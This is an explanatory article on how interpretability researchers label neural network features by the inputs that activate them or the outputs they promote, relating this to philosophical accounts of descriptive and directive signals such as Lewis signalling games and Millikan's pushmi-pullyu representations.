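# Describing neural network features by what activates them or by what they promote, and whether this separates describing from directing

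## Features inside a network, and signals that describe or direct

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It computes these probabilities using billions of numbers that are set by training rather than by a programmer, and interpretability researchers try to work out how that computation works. Their basic unit is the *feature*, a neuron or a direction in the network's internal activations that they treat as one unit of meaning. Features come without labels, so researchers label them by looking either at the inputs that activate the feature (an *input-centric description*) or at what its activation promotes or suppresses (an *output-centric description*).

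The two labels can be quite different. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it moves the model's output towards the concept of war. Someone might therefore label it "business competition" from the inputs alone or "war" from the outputs alone. Taking both into account, it makes more sense to say that the feature promotes talk of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

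This feature could mean something like a report, "this passage is about commercial rivalry", or something like an instruction, "bring in the vocabulary of war". Philosophers call the content of a report *descriptive* or *indicative*. It represents how things are, and it is wrong if they are otherwise. The content of an instruction is *directive* or *imperative*. It represents what is to be done, and it is unfulfilled if nobody does it. The two kinds of label might match these two kinds of content, with a feature's inputs showing what it describes and its outputs showing what it directs. Whether they do depends partly on how features work and partly on the older question of what makes any signal a description or a command.

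### How a feature reads and writes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the *residual stream*, at each token's position. This vector typically has a few thousand numbers. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back. A matrix called the *unembedding* then turns the final vector into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next.

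Because layers add to the stream, one can take a vector from any depth and ask which tokens it would favour if it went straight to the unembedding. This shortcut is the *logit lens*. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write it as

ℓ(x) = W_Uᵀ LN(x)

where W_U is the unembedding and LN is the normalisation that the model applies just before it. The lens skips whatever the layers in between would have done with the vector, which matters little near the end of the network and may matter a great deal near the beginning.

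The obvious candidates for features are the neurons, the individual units inside a layer. Many of them respond to several unrelated things. The likely reason, as Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, explain, is that a model represents more features than it has directions and so has to pack them on top of one another. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for unpacking them. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

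a(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It turns x into a long list of feature strengths, a, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The second line is the decoder, which builds an approximation x̂ of the original vector from the remaining strengths. For a single feature i, the encoder has a vector that measures how strongly the feature is present, called the *encoder direction*. The decoder has a vector with separate weights that determines what the feature contributes to the sum, called the *decoder direction*.

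A feature's encoder and decoder directions could differ greatly. Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, the encoder direction is (1, 0), the bias is −1, and σ turns negative numbers into zero. The vector (3, 0) gives the feature a strength of 2, while (0, 3) gives it a strength of 0. If the decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8), the feature at strength 2 adds (1.2, 1.6) to the stream, mostly along the second axis, which the encoder ignores.

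Real SAEs are usually less extreme. Liu and Deng treat each feature as a pair, an encoder vector that reads from the residual stream and a decoder vector that writes into it, but they find the two closely aligned in the SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Even perfect alignment would not force the two labels to agree, because the earlier layers determine which texts push the stream along a given direction, while the later layers determine what effect that push has.

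The word "writes" needs a small caution because the SAE is not part of the language model. Researchers train it afterwards on recorded activations. But they can set one feature's strength to zero and decode again, which amounts to subtracting that feature's contribution from the stream. Liu and Deng point out that if everything else stays fixed, any later change in the model's computation comes from that subtraction.

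Researchers use separate experimental tools to study describing and directing. The tool for describing is a *probe*, a simple classifier (usually a single direction) trained to read a property from the network's activations, such as whether a sentence is true or which language it is in. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a set of linear probes without known labels, in which the encoder detects and the decoder generates.

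A successful linear probe shows that an internal state contains information in a usable format, but it cannot show that the system uses that information. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four things that people conflate when they call an internal state a representation. The state may carry information; the information may be useful for the system's goals; it may be in a format that the rest of the system could use; and the system may actually use it. When a rat looks for food in a maze, the texture of the walls might be easy to decode from its brain but irrelevant to finding the food. The retina's signals contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs much more processing. A state can also hold information that is both relevant and easy to decode without the system using it.

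*Steering* tests for effects. It means changing a feature's strength, or adding a direction to the activations, while the model runs. Arad and colleagues raise a feature's strength by a multiple s of the largest feature activation on the prompt, a_i + s·a_max, and then decode as usual. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) skips the encoder and adds the decoder direction itself, scaled to unit length, at every token position:

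h_steered = h + c·ŵ

The right size for c depends on the model. The stream's average length on the test prompts was about 1,577 in a Qwen model and 35 in a Llama model, so the coefficients ran up to 1,000 for Qwen and 10 for Llama. In one of Arad and colleagues' examples, the feature's top tokens under the logit lens are all forms of the word "hair". At a well-chosen strength, the model continued the prompt "She saw" with a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. When the strength was too high, it only repeated "hair". Steering is therefore good evidence that pushing on a feature has an effect, but weaker evidence about what the feature does at its ordinary strength in ordinary text.

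### The hawk and the bush

Neither tool settles whether a feature is more like a report or an order, and the same difficulty arises outside neural networks. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis set out to defend the idea that meaning rests on convention against W. V. Quine's attack. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) recount in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* that Lewis began with simple examples and modelled them as an interaction between making a sign and interpreting it. One example was Paul Revere's signal, in which a single lantern meant that the British were coming by land and two lanterns meant that they were coming by water.

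The smallest version has two states of the world, two signals and two acts. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, sets it out as follows. Nature picks a state at random, each with equal probability. The sender sees the state and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players get 1 if the receiver performs it and 0 otherwise. Say the states are a hawk overhead and a leopard on the ground, the acts are hiding in a bush and climbing a tree, and the signals are two arbitrary calls, A and B. Each player has four possible rules, and their average payoffs are these:

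| Sender's rule | Hide on A, climb on B | Climb on A, hide on B | Always hide | Always climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for hawk, B for leopard | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| B for hawk, A for leopard | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always B | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Lewis called the two cells with a payoff of 1 signalling systems. In each, communication is perfect, and either player would lose by switching rules alone. The calls are conventional because there are two such systems, and call A would work just as well for the leopard.

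In the first system, A could mean "a hawk is overhead" or "hide". Both readings fit every occasion on which the sender uses A, because a hawk always comes before it and hiding always comes after. More rounds would only add more cases of both. Mistakes don't settle the meaning either, because they can be described under both readings. If the sender calls A under an empty sky, one can say that the call was false, and if the receiver hears A and stays in the open, one can say that the receiver disobeyed.

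*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) takes up Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a list of groceries that doesn't match what is in the bag. If people are using the list to shop, the mistake is in the bag, but if they are using it as an inventory, the mistake is in the list, even though the words are the same. In the two-state game, the signal has only one use, which connects the hawk (the state) to the bush (the act), so its use doesn't settle whether it describes or directs. Lewis noticed this ambiguity. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (Franke, 2012) describes the meanings that evolve in such games as apparent hybrids of assertions and directives.

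### Who has to think

Lewis suggested looking at who deliberates. If the sender passes on what it sees and the receiver has to work out what to do, the signal is indicative, a "signal-that". If the sender works out what to do and the receiver just does it, the signal is imperative, a "signal-to". If both descriptions fit, the signal is neutral.

Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, built this into the game by having each player also choose whether to deliberate. In one state, the players get their payoff only if the sender deliberates and the receiver doesn't, because danger is close and the receiver must act immediately. In the other state, only the receiver should deliberate. Each side has sixteen strategies, and only two combinations are strict equilibria, meaning that either player would do worse by changing strategy alone. In simulated evolution,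 every population ended up at one of these two, with one imperative and one indicative signal. When Huttegger relaxed the payoffs, so that players could sometimes succeed despite the wrong division of labour, about 80% of populations still reached one of the two equilibria. In the rest, one side always deliberated and the other never did.

California ground squirrels seem to have one alarm call for birds of prey and another for predators on the ground. But they sometimes give the "aerial" call for a ground predator that is close, and the "ground" call for a bird that is far away. The calls make more sense if the "aerial" call means roughly "take cover now" and the "ground" call means "there is a predator about, keep an eye on it".

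Huttegger uses "deliberation" to mean any mechanism that processes information and eventually produces an output, and a single cell could qualify. We can therefore apply the criterion to a neural network without assuming that its layers think. This broad definition also makes the distinction between describing and directing a matter of degree.

Chen reports two objections to the deliberation criterion. Michael Franke objects that linguists do not classify sentences by checking whether the speaker or the hearer has deliberated. That seems fair for English but less worrying for features, which have no grammar. Kevin Zollman's objection is harder to dismiss. He holds that an indicative should carry perfect information about the state but not about the act, and that an imperative should do the reverse. In Huttegger's equilibria, both signals carry perfect information about both, so the criterion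 can call a signal imperative even though an observer could infer the state of the world from it.

### Signals that face both ways

Ruth Millikan argues that some representations both describe and direct, and that these are the primitive kind. She calls them *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. For example, when a hen finds food and calls, her chicks come and eat. The call has a directive content, roughly "come here and eat", and a descriptive one, roughly "there is food here now". It leads directly to the chick's action, without the chick first forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat, and drawing a conclusion.

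Millikan's definitions use the notion of *proper function*, which is, very roughly, the effect that explains why things of a certain type keep appearing. A representation is directive when its proper function is to guide whatever uses it towards bringing about the condition it represents. It is descriptive when the user's normal response to it can succeed as designed only if some condition holds. The hen's call is both. It exists because it brings chicks to food, and it helps them only if the food is there.

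Millikan argues that such a representation is more than a description combined with a directive. Acting on a pure description requires combining it with a goal, and acting on a pure directive requires combining it with facts. Both therefore require machinery for practical inference, which the chick doesn't need. She suspects that human intentions also describe and direct at once. For example, an intention to go to the shop both leads a person to go there and lets them plan the afternoon around being out. Here what is described and what is directed are the same, whereas with the hen they differ.

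### A feature as a signal

These ideas carry over fairly naturally to a network by analogy. The input text corresponds to the state that the sender observes, the layers before the feature to the sender, the feature to the signal, the later layers to the receiver, and the output to the act. For the feature from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the state is a passage about commercial competition, and the act is a higher probability for words about war.

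Put this way, an input-centric description names the state and an output-centric description names the act. The difference between them doesn't by itself show whether a feature describes or directs, because the hen's call linked a hawk to a bush and was as much a description as a command. Under the deliberation criterion, the answer depends on how much processing later layers still do once the feature is active. If they combine it with a good deal of other information before anything reaches the output, the feature looks more like an indicative. If its decoder direction acts more or less directly on the unembedding and raises the logit for "war", it looks more like an imperative, or like the hen's call.

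The comparison with the game is inexact in places. A receiver in the game gets one signal, while a layer gets the whole stream, with many features active at once. The model itself also may not use an SAE feature as a unit. Training is a rough counterpart to the shared payoff, since weights persist because they improved the model's predictions, but it rewards the network as a whole and assigns no sender or receiver roles within it.

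The distinction between describing and directing matters because people would like to find out what a network is aiming at by looking inside it. A *goal representation* is an internal state that sets the outcome towards which a system adapts its actions across circumstances. Many internal states represent outcomes without setting them as goals. A chess program, for example, has to represent being checkmated in order to avoid it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, where they point out that believing a house is on fire is very different from intending to bring that about, though the proposition is the same. They consider how a network might realise that difference an under-investigated question.

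An agent's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it is pursuing a target, because an agent that never reaches the target may be pursuing it competently with a bad map. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes on the activations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B to recover the model's picture of its grid world, then checks whether the model's moves make sense given that picture. The recovered map is useful for judging the moves, but it is a description and doesn't direct the agent toward the target, since an agent that wanted to avoid the target could use a map with the target marked on it equally well.

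An output-centric label is closer to describing action, but it can also mislead. The business-and-war feature promotes war in the sense that it makes the word "war" more likely to appear. If it directs anything, it directs word choice, and the phrase "bidding war" in a model's story about a takeover isn't evidence that the model is aiming to cause fighting.

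## Describing a feature by the inputs that activate it

The label "business competition" comes from reading the texts that activate a feature and working out what they have in common. Researchers used to do this by hand, which was feasible for a few neurons but not for a whole network. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the job by having GPT-4 write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. OpenAI published all the labels. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 out of 1, but most scored poorly.

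### From a corpus to a label

Later pipelines follow the same steps. Researchers first run a large collection of text, or *corpus*, through the model and record how strongly each feature activates (or "fires") on each token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens. For each feature, researchers then pick out short excerpts in which it fired. The excerpts where it fired most strongly are its *maximum-activating examples*.

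Another language model, the *explainer*, reads the excerpts with the activating tokens marked and writes a label. One feature fired on excerpts such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer labeled it as words for movement or change, often a return or a reversal. Finally, a language model uses only the label to predict where the feature fires in other texts.

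A feature's label depends on which excerpts the explainer sees. Labels based only on the strongest examples tend to be precise but too narrow, because they miss what the feature does when it fires weakly. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) showed that a neuron's weaker activations also account for much of its effect on the output. Examples from the whole range, however, can lead the explainer to write a label vague enough to cover them all. A mix is a reasonable compromise. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer gets up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range, and the scoring uses separate articles.

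### Four ways to score a label

A July 2024 blog post by the research group EleutherAI gives the hypothetical example of a feature that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

In *simulation*, the original method, a language model uses the label to predict the feature's strength at every token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. *Detection* is coarser, since the model only picks which whole passages should activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, tokens are marked correctly in some passages and at random in others, and the model judges whether each passage is marked correctly.

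*Generation* has the model write new texts to fit the label. In the version that Gur-Arieh and colleagues use, it writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. They take the feature's highest activation in each sentence, average these within each set, and accept the label if

m̄_activating > m̄_neutral

The two faulty labels would fare roughly as follows:

| Test | "The word 'stop'" | "'Stop' after 'don't'" |
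|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Scores well, since few random texts mention a bus stop | Loses marks on "won't stop" |
| Detection | Scores well, for the same reason | Loses marks on passages with "won't stop" |
| Fuzzing | Scores well, since "stop" is always the right token | Loses marks when "stop" is correctly marked after "won't" |
| Generation | Most of the new sentences don't activate the feature | Scores well, since all of the new sentences contain "don't stop" |

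Random examples are a weak test of whether a label is too broad. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, describe a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored each label on five top examples and five random ones. If, say, one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, and when none does, the label could still get a perfect score.

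The obvious fix is to test labels on near misses. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* uses sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses passages that activate a feature with a similar decoder direction but not the feature being tested.

Generating new sentences from a label is better at catching labels that are too broad, but comparing mean activations is a lenient test. If one of the five "stop" sentences contains "don't stop" and reaches a strength of 8, while all the other sentences stay at 0, the means are 1.6 and 0 and the label passes. EleutherAI instead counted how many of ten new sentences activated the feature, and found that a significant share of labels didn't produce sentences that activated their features.

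A label can score well on detection without identifying which token matters, so "encouragement to keep going" might do well without mentioning "stop". Fuzzing tests whether the label identifies the token, but a label that ignores the context can still score well. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both. In their comparison with human ratings of 81 labels, fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation, at 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, EleutherAI found that the judging model did very badly on wrongly marked passages, so some labels may score well on fuzzing because the judge accepts almost any marking.

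Labels with high scores can also be quite inaccurate. Huang and colleagues used new sentences to test 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in simulation. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted the label, and the label covered only 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, labels with higher simulation scores were no more accurate than the others.

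### Vague labels and features with several meanings

Some labels are hard to test because it isn't clear what they cover. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks, and more than 30% of the GPT-2 XL labels contain the phrase "related to". Short labels can also make different features look the same. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 hand-labelled features and found only 235 distinct labels, with "plural nouns" covering 101 features.

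Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace English with a small formal language, loosely modelled on the search patterns that programmers use. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches any form of a word, and a *field* matches anything in a category, such as colours. One can put these in sequence, allow alternatives, or restrict them to a context such as politics. A label for the "stop" feature could be

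`([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`

These labels did about as well as English ones on standard tests. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two English-language methods. Given different samples of a feature's examples, the explainer wrote identical labels 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the English methods. The higher rate is partly because a small language has fewer ways to say the same thing, but the consistency makes duplicate features easier to find.

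In a study with 24 AI experts, participants read a label and wrote phrases that should activate the feature, plus a near miss that shouldn't. They did as well or better with the formal labels on 9 of 12 features. Some formal labels were too terse, however. For example, `[:field musician:]` wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would strongly activate a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians. When a feature has many unrelated triggers, its label can become an incoherent list.

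Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, deal with such features by giving each one several labels. They collect 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sort them into five clusters by meaning, and have a language model label each cluster. To score a label, they have a model write ten texts that fit it, then compute the probability that one of these activates the feature more strongly than a random text does. A score of 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the scores of single labels from earlier input-centric methods:

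| Features | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The best-of-five column makes the method look better than it is, because the method gets five attempts at each feature. The average seems a fairer measure, since each label implies that texts of its kind activate the feature. On average, the method is ahead only for GPT-2 XL, and only slightly. Multiple labels look more useful for neurons, which often respond to unrelated things, than for SAE features. The method may still be good at showing which features have several meanings. Seven people rated eight features for this, and their ratings largely agreed with the automatic ones.

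### Dependence on the corpus

A label can only reflect the texts the researchers used. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. In questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with the dates of events. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, the neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

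Random directions in BERT's activation space produced recognisable patterns 82% of the time, about as often as neurons did (80%) and far more often than random sets of sentences (14%). This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. A convincing theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction is a meaningful unit of the network.

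The scores of SAE features are unstable too. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring while varying the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the label. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. Average scores were fairly stable, but individual features' scores were not. In simulation and detection, the ten best features from different draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or less.

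Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a feature for computer code should do badly on Wikipedia. But the simulation rankings also disagreed between two corpora of general web text, which is harder to explain that way. Detection was the most stable test overall, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout.

Other features never fire on the corpus, so the explainer has no activating examples to describe. In an SAE with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired on their 10 million tokens. The figure fell to 5% when they used longer passages of 1,024 tokens, and to 1% when they kept the original short passages but switched to a corpus closer to the training data. A feature that looks "dead" may fire on different text, and output-centric methods can sometimes help find that text.

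### Correlated properties and causal influence

Even with a suitable corpus, the explainer may describe a property that the examples share but that doesn't activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written to fit the label didn't activate it.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out that a feature that responds only to the word "wait" can be mistaken for a feature for reasoning, because written-out reasoning often contains such words. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tested for this by removing the cue words while keeping the reasoning, and by removing the reasoning while keeping the cue words. Without the cue words, features from two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5% of passages in which the writer backtracks, while a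 feature from an SAE trained on longer chunks of text detected 66%.

A label could describe exactly what activates a feature without explaining what the feature does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might indicate that the next word should start with a capital letter, or help the model count sentences. The neuron would have the same maximum-activating examples and the same label in either case.

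Huang and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-2 XL neurons had any influence on the concepts in their labels. Suppose the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run it again on the same prompt but set the tested neurons to the values they take when the year is 2000. If those neurons carry the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran tests like this on unit conversion, comparing numbers, verb tenses and capital cities.

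Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much influence as neurons chosen at random, except on tasks with numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had far more influence than either group, so the network did contain neurons that mattered for these concepts, but the labels were a poor way to find them. The influence came from large groups of neurons, and the researchers found no task where changing a single neuron changed the model's answer. They tested individual neurons in an old model, and labels for SAE features may work better.

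## Describing a feature by the outputs it promotes

GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL without any information about how they affected the model's output, so the labels were unsurprisingly a poor guide to those effects. To make an output-centric label, researchers instead find the tokens that become more likely when a feature is active and have an explainer model summarise them.

### Keys and values

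The approach grew out of work on feed-forward layers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately and contains most of the neurons that researchers label. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat each of these neurons as a pair of vectors. Leaving out bias terms, the feed-forward part turns a residual-stream vector x into

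FF(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The *key* kᵢ measures how well the stream matches some pattern, and the function f turns the match into a strength mᵢ. The *value* vᵢ is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream, scaled by mᵢ. An SAE feature has the same structure, with the encoder direction as its key and the decoder direction as its value.

To see what the keys match, graduate students read the 25 passages that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons in a 16-layer model. They found at least one pattern for every key, such as passages about TV shows. The researchers multiplied each value by the unembedding and ranked the tokens to see which ones it promotes. For one value in layer 15, "each" ranked first. It was also the next word in 68% of the 50 passages that best matched the neuron's key, including one about bees and wasps that resemble each other.

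Such neat rules are uncommon. In layers 1 to 10, the value's top token almost never matched the next word of the key's best passage. From layer 11, the rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004% but still low. The test is strict because it compares a single token with a single passage.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what one neuron does to the probability of a token w. If e_w is the token's vector in the unembedding, and one ignores normalisation and later layers,

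p(w | x + mv) ∝ exp(e_w · x) × exp(m e_w · v)

The neuron multiplies the token's weight by exp(m e_w · v). Training fixes e_w · v, so only m depends on the input. Suppose e_w · v is 0.5 for "coffee" and −0.25 for "treaty", and m is 4. The neuron multiplies the weight of "coffee" by e², or about 7.4, and the weight of "treaty" by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so "coffee" becomes about 20 times likelier relative to "treaty". As long as m is positive, the input determines how much the neuron changes the weights but not which tokens it promotes, so one can write an output-centric label without running any text through the model.

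In GPT-2, annotators matched 37% of the values' top 30 tokens to a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. One value's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". The researchers then searched the lists and found ten values that promote words like "safe" and "thank". When they increased the weights of these values, the share of toxic completions on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, with a modest loss of fluency. Because they had picked the values by reading token lists, this is decent evidence that the lists predict real effects.

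### Reading the weights

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this into an automatic labelling method, *vocabulary projection*. For a feature with vector v_f, they compute

w = W_U LayerNorm(v_f)

which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For a neuron, v_f is its value, and for an SAE feature it is the decoder direction. GPT-4o mini then reads the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens and writes a label. This is the logit lens applied to one feature rather than to the whole stream.

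*Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post about the same work, describes a feature in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. The words that most activate it include "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and its top output tokens include "week", "weekend", "day" and "year". The feature seems to detect events and promote words for when they happen, as in "election year".

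The formula normalises the feature's vector by itself, whereas the model normalises the whole stream. This probably has little effect on the list, because normalisation mainly divides the vector by a single number, which changes the size of the scores but not their order. However, the scores don't measure how strongly the feature promotes an output in a real text.

Many features don't produce a coherent list. Liu and Deng ran the same projection on whole SAEs and counted a feature as coherent if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of features in the Gemma 2 SAEs passed, though the share ranges from 10% with strict cut-offs to 50% with loose ones. The spelling requirement also seems too demanding, because a list like "coffee, tea, soda" would score badly on it.

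When the list of tokens a feature promotes is coherent, it usually corresponds to something the feature does. Liu and Deng set such features to zero in the text where each fired most strongly. The logit of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a feature of similar size with an incoherent list changed the same token's logit by at most 0.13.

### Turning the feature up

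The other method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, *token change*, intervenes in the model. They take 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each and record the logits at every position. They then run the prompts again with the feature clamped to a high value m, and average the difference for each token:

Δ_w = (1/1,024) Σ [logit_w with the feature clamped to m − logit_w without]

The sum runs over all 1,024 positions. GPT-4o mini writes the label from the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most.

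Gur-Arieh and colleagues call token change causal and vocabulary projection correlative. "Correlative" slightly understates what projection measures, because projection calculates the feature's direct contribution to the logits. It omits any effects the feature has through later layers. Token change includes those effects, but its results depend on the prompts and on the size of m. The two methods often give similar labels.

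Projection also needs much less compute, at one matrix multiplication per feature. The paper's estimate for token change is even lower, but it appears to cover a single feature. Each feature needs its own clamped run of 1,024 tokens, so labelling the roughly 240,000 feed-forward neurons in Gemma 2 2B would take about 245 million tokens. The corpus run that the paper uses to find maximum-activating examples takes 3.2 million tokens and covers every neuron at once, so token change needs less compute only when labelling a small share of the neurons.

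### Scoring a label on steered text

To test an output-centric label, one has to steer the feature and see whether the label fits the resulting text, because one can't judge the label from sentences that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues call their version of this test *intervention scoring*. They designed it for "output features", whose effects are easier to describe than what activates them. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description.

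They start with 40 passages in which the feature fires and cut each one off at the first token where it does. From that token on, they add to the feature's strength. For ten of the passages, an explainer sees which next tokens gained the most probability and writes a label. For the other 30, the model continues the text by up to eight tokens, once with the intervention and once without. A second language model then estimates how probable the label is as a description of each continuation. The score is the average gain:

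S = E[log p(label | steered text)] − E[log p(label | normal text)]

If the label "reputation" has a log probability of −4 after the steered text and −7 after the normal text, the gain is 3, so the label is about 20 times more probable after the steered text.

A strong enough push would make almost any feature easy to label. If the model just repeats "hair", the label "hair" gets an excellent score. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal strength, which they measure by the *KL divergence* between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention:

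D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_w p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

Here p is the normal distribution and q is the steered one, and the divergence is zero when they are identical. For each feature, the researchers search for the push that gives the chosen average divergence, to within about 10%. Labels for real SAE features scored higher than labels shuffled between features and higher than labels for the features of a randomly initialised SAE, so the score reflects something about the individual feature. Features with poor input-centric labels tended to score slightly higher on this test.

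### Picking one set of texts out of three

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also match features by KL divergence, but they have a judge choose between sets of texts. For each of three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", they clamp the feature to four values, two positive and two negative, chosen to give divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. The model continues the prompt by up to 25 tokens at each value, which makes 12 texts in all. They do the same for two random features, then show GPT-4o mini the label and all three sets and ask which set matches the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

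Guessing therefore inflates the raw scores. If the judge recognises the right set for a share r of features and guesses for the rest, its score is r + (1 − r)/3. A score of 60% would then mean that it recognised the right set for only 40% of features.

Imprecise descriptions can also pass the test, because the two other features are random. "Conflict" or "the military" would probably distinguish the business-and-war feature's texts from texts about cookery and punctuation as easily as "war" would. Choosing other features with similar output tokens would make the test harder, much as near misses make input-centric tests harder.

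In another respect the test may be too hard, because the judge has to find the theme in six texts and ignore six others produced by negative clamps, which push against whatever the feature promotes. For a feature labelled "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", the positive clamps produced texts about epidemics, crises and an invasion of worms in a barn, while the negative clamps produced remarks about films and software.

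Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the test is noisy. In their comparison on 100 features, the judge chose the right set more often than three graduate students did. People seem to struggle to spot a faint theme across a dozen odd fragments, so the noise may come more from the texts than from the judge.

### Waking "dead" features

Output-centric labels can also suggest inputs for "dead" features, which make up as much as 29% of some SAEs for Gemma 2. A dead feature has no activating examples, but one can still project its decoder direction onto the vocabulary.

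Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features from Gemma 2 2B and built about 1,600 prompts for each. A language model wrote 150 of these prompts as sentences to fit the output-centric labels. The rest were random combinations of the tokens the two methods had listed. The researchers counted a feature as revived if any prompt activated it. One revived feature had top tokens related to games and players and fired on a phrase about player agency and branching narratives. When the researchers amplified it, Gemma wrote about updates to a game and looking for friends to play with.

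They report reviving 9.1% of the features in feed-forward layers and 62% of those in the residual stream. These percentages don't quite fit the rest of the paper, which describes a sample split equally between the two types, or 925 of each:

| SAE type | Features revived | Reported share | Sample size this implies | Share if the sample was 925 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 85 | 9.1% | about 934 | 9.2% |
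| Residual stream | 491 | 62% | about 792 | 53% |

The implied samples add up to about 1,726, roughly 124 short. The researchers may have dropped some residual-stream features. Either way, they revived 576 features, about a third of the total, and the gap between the two types is large.

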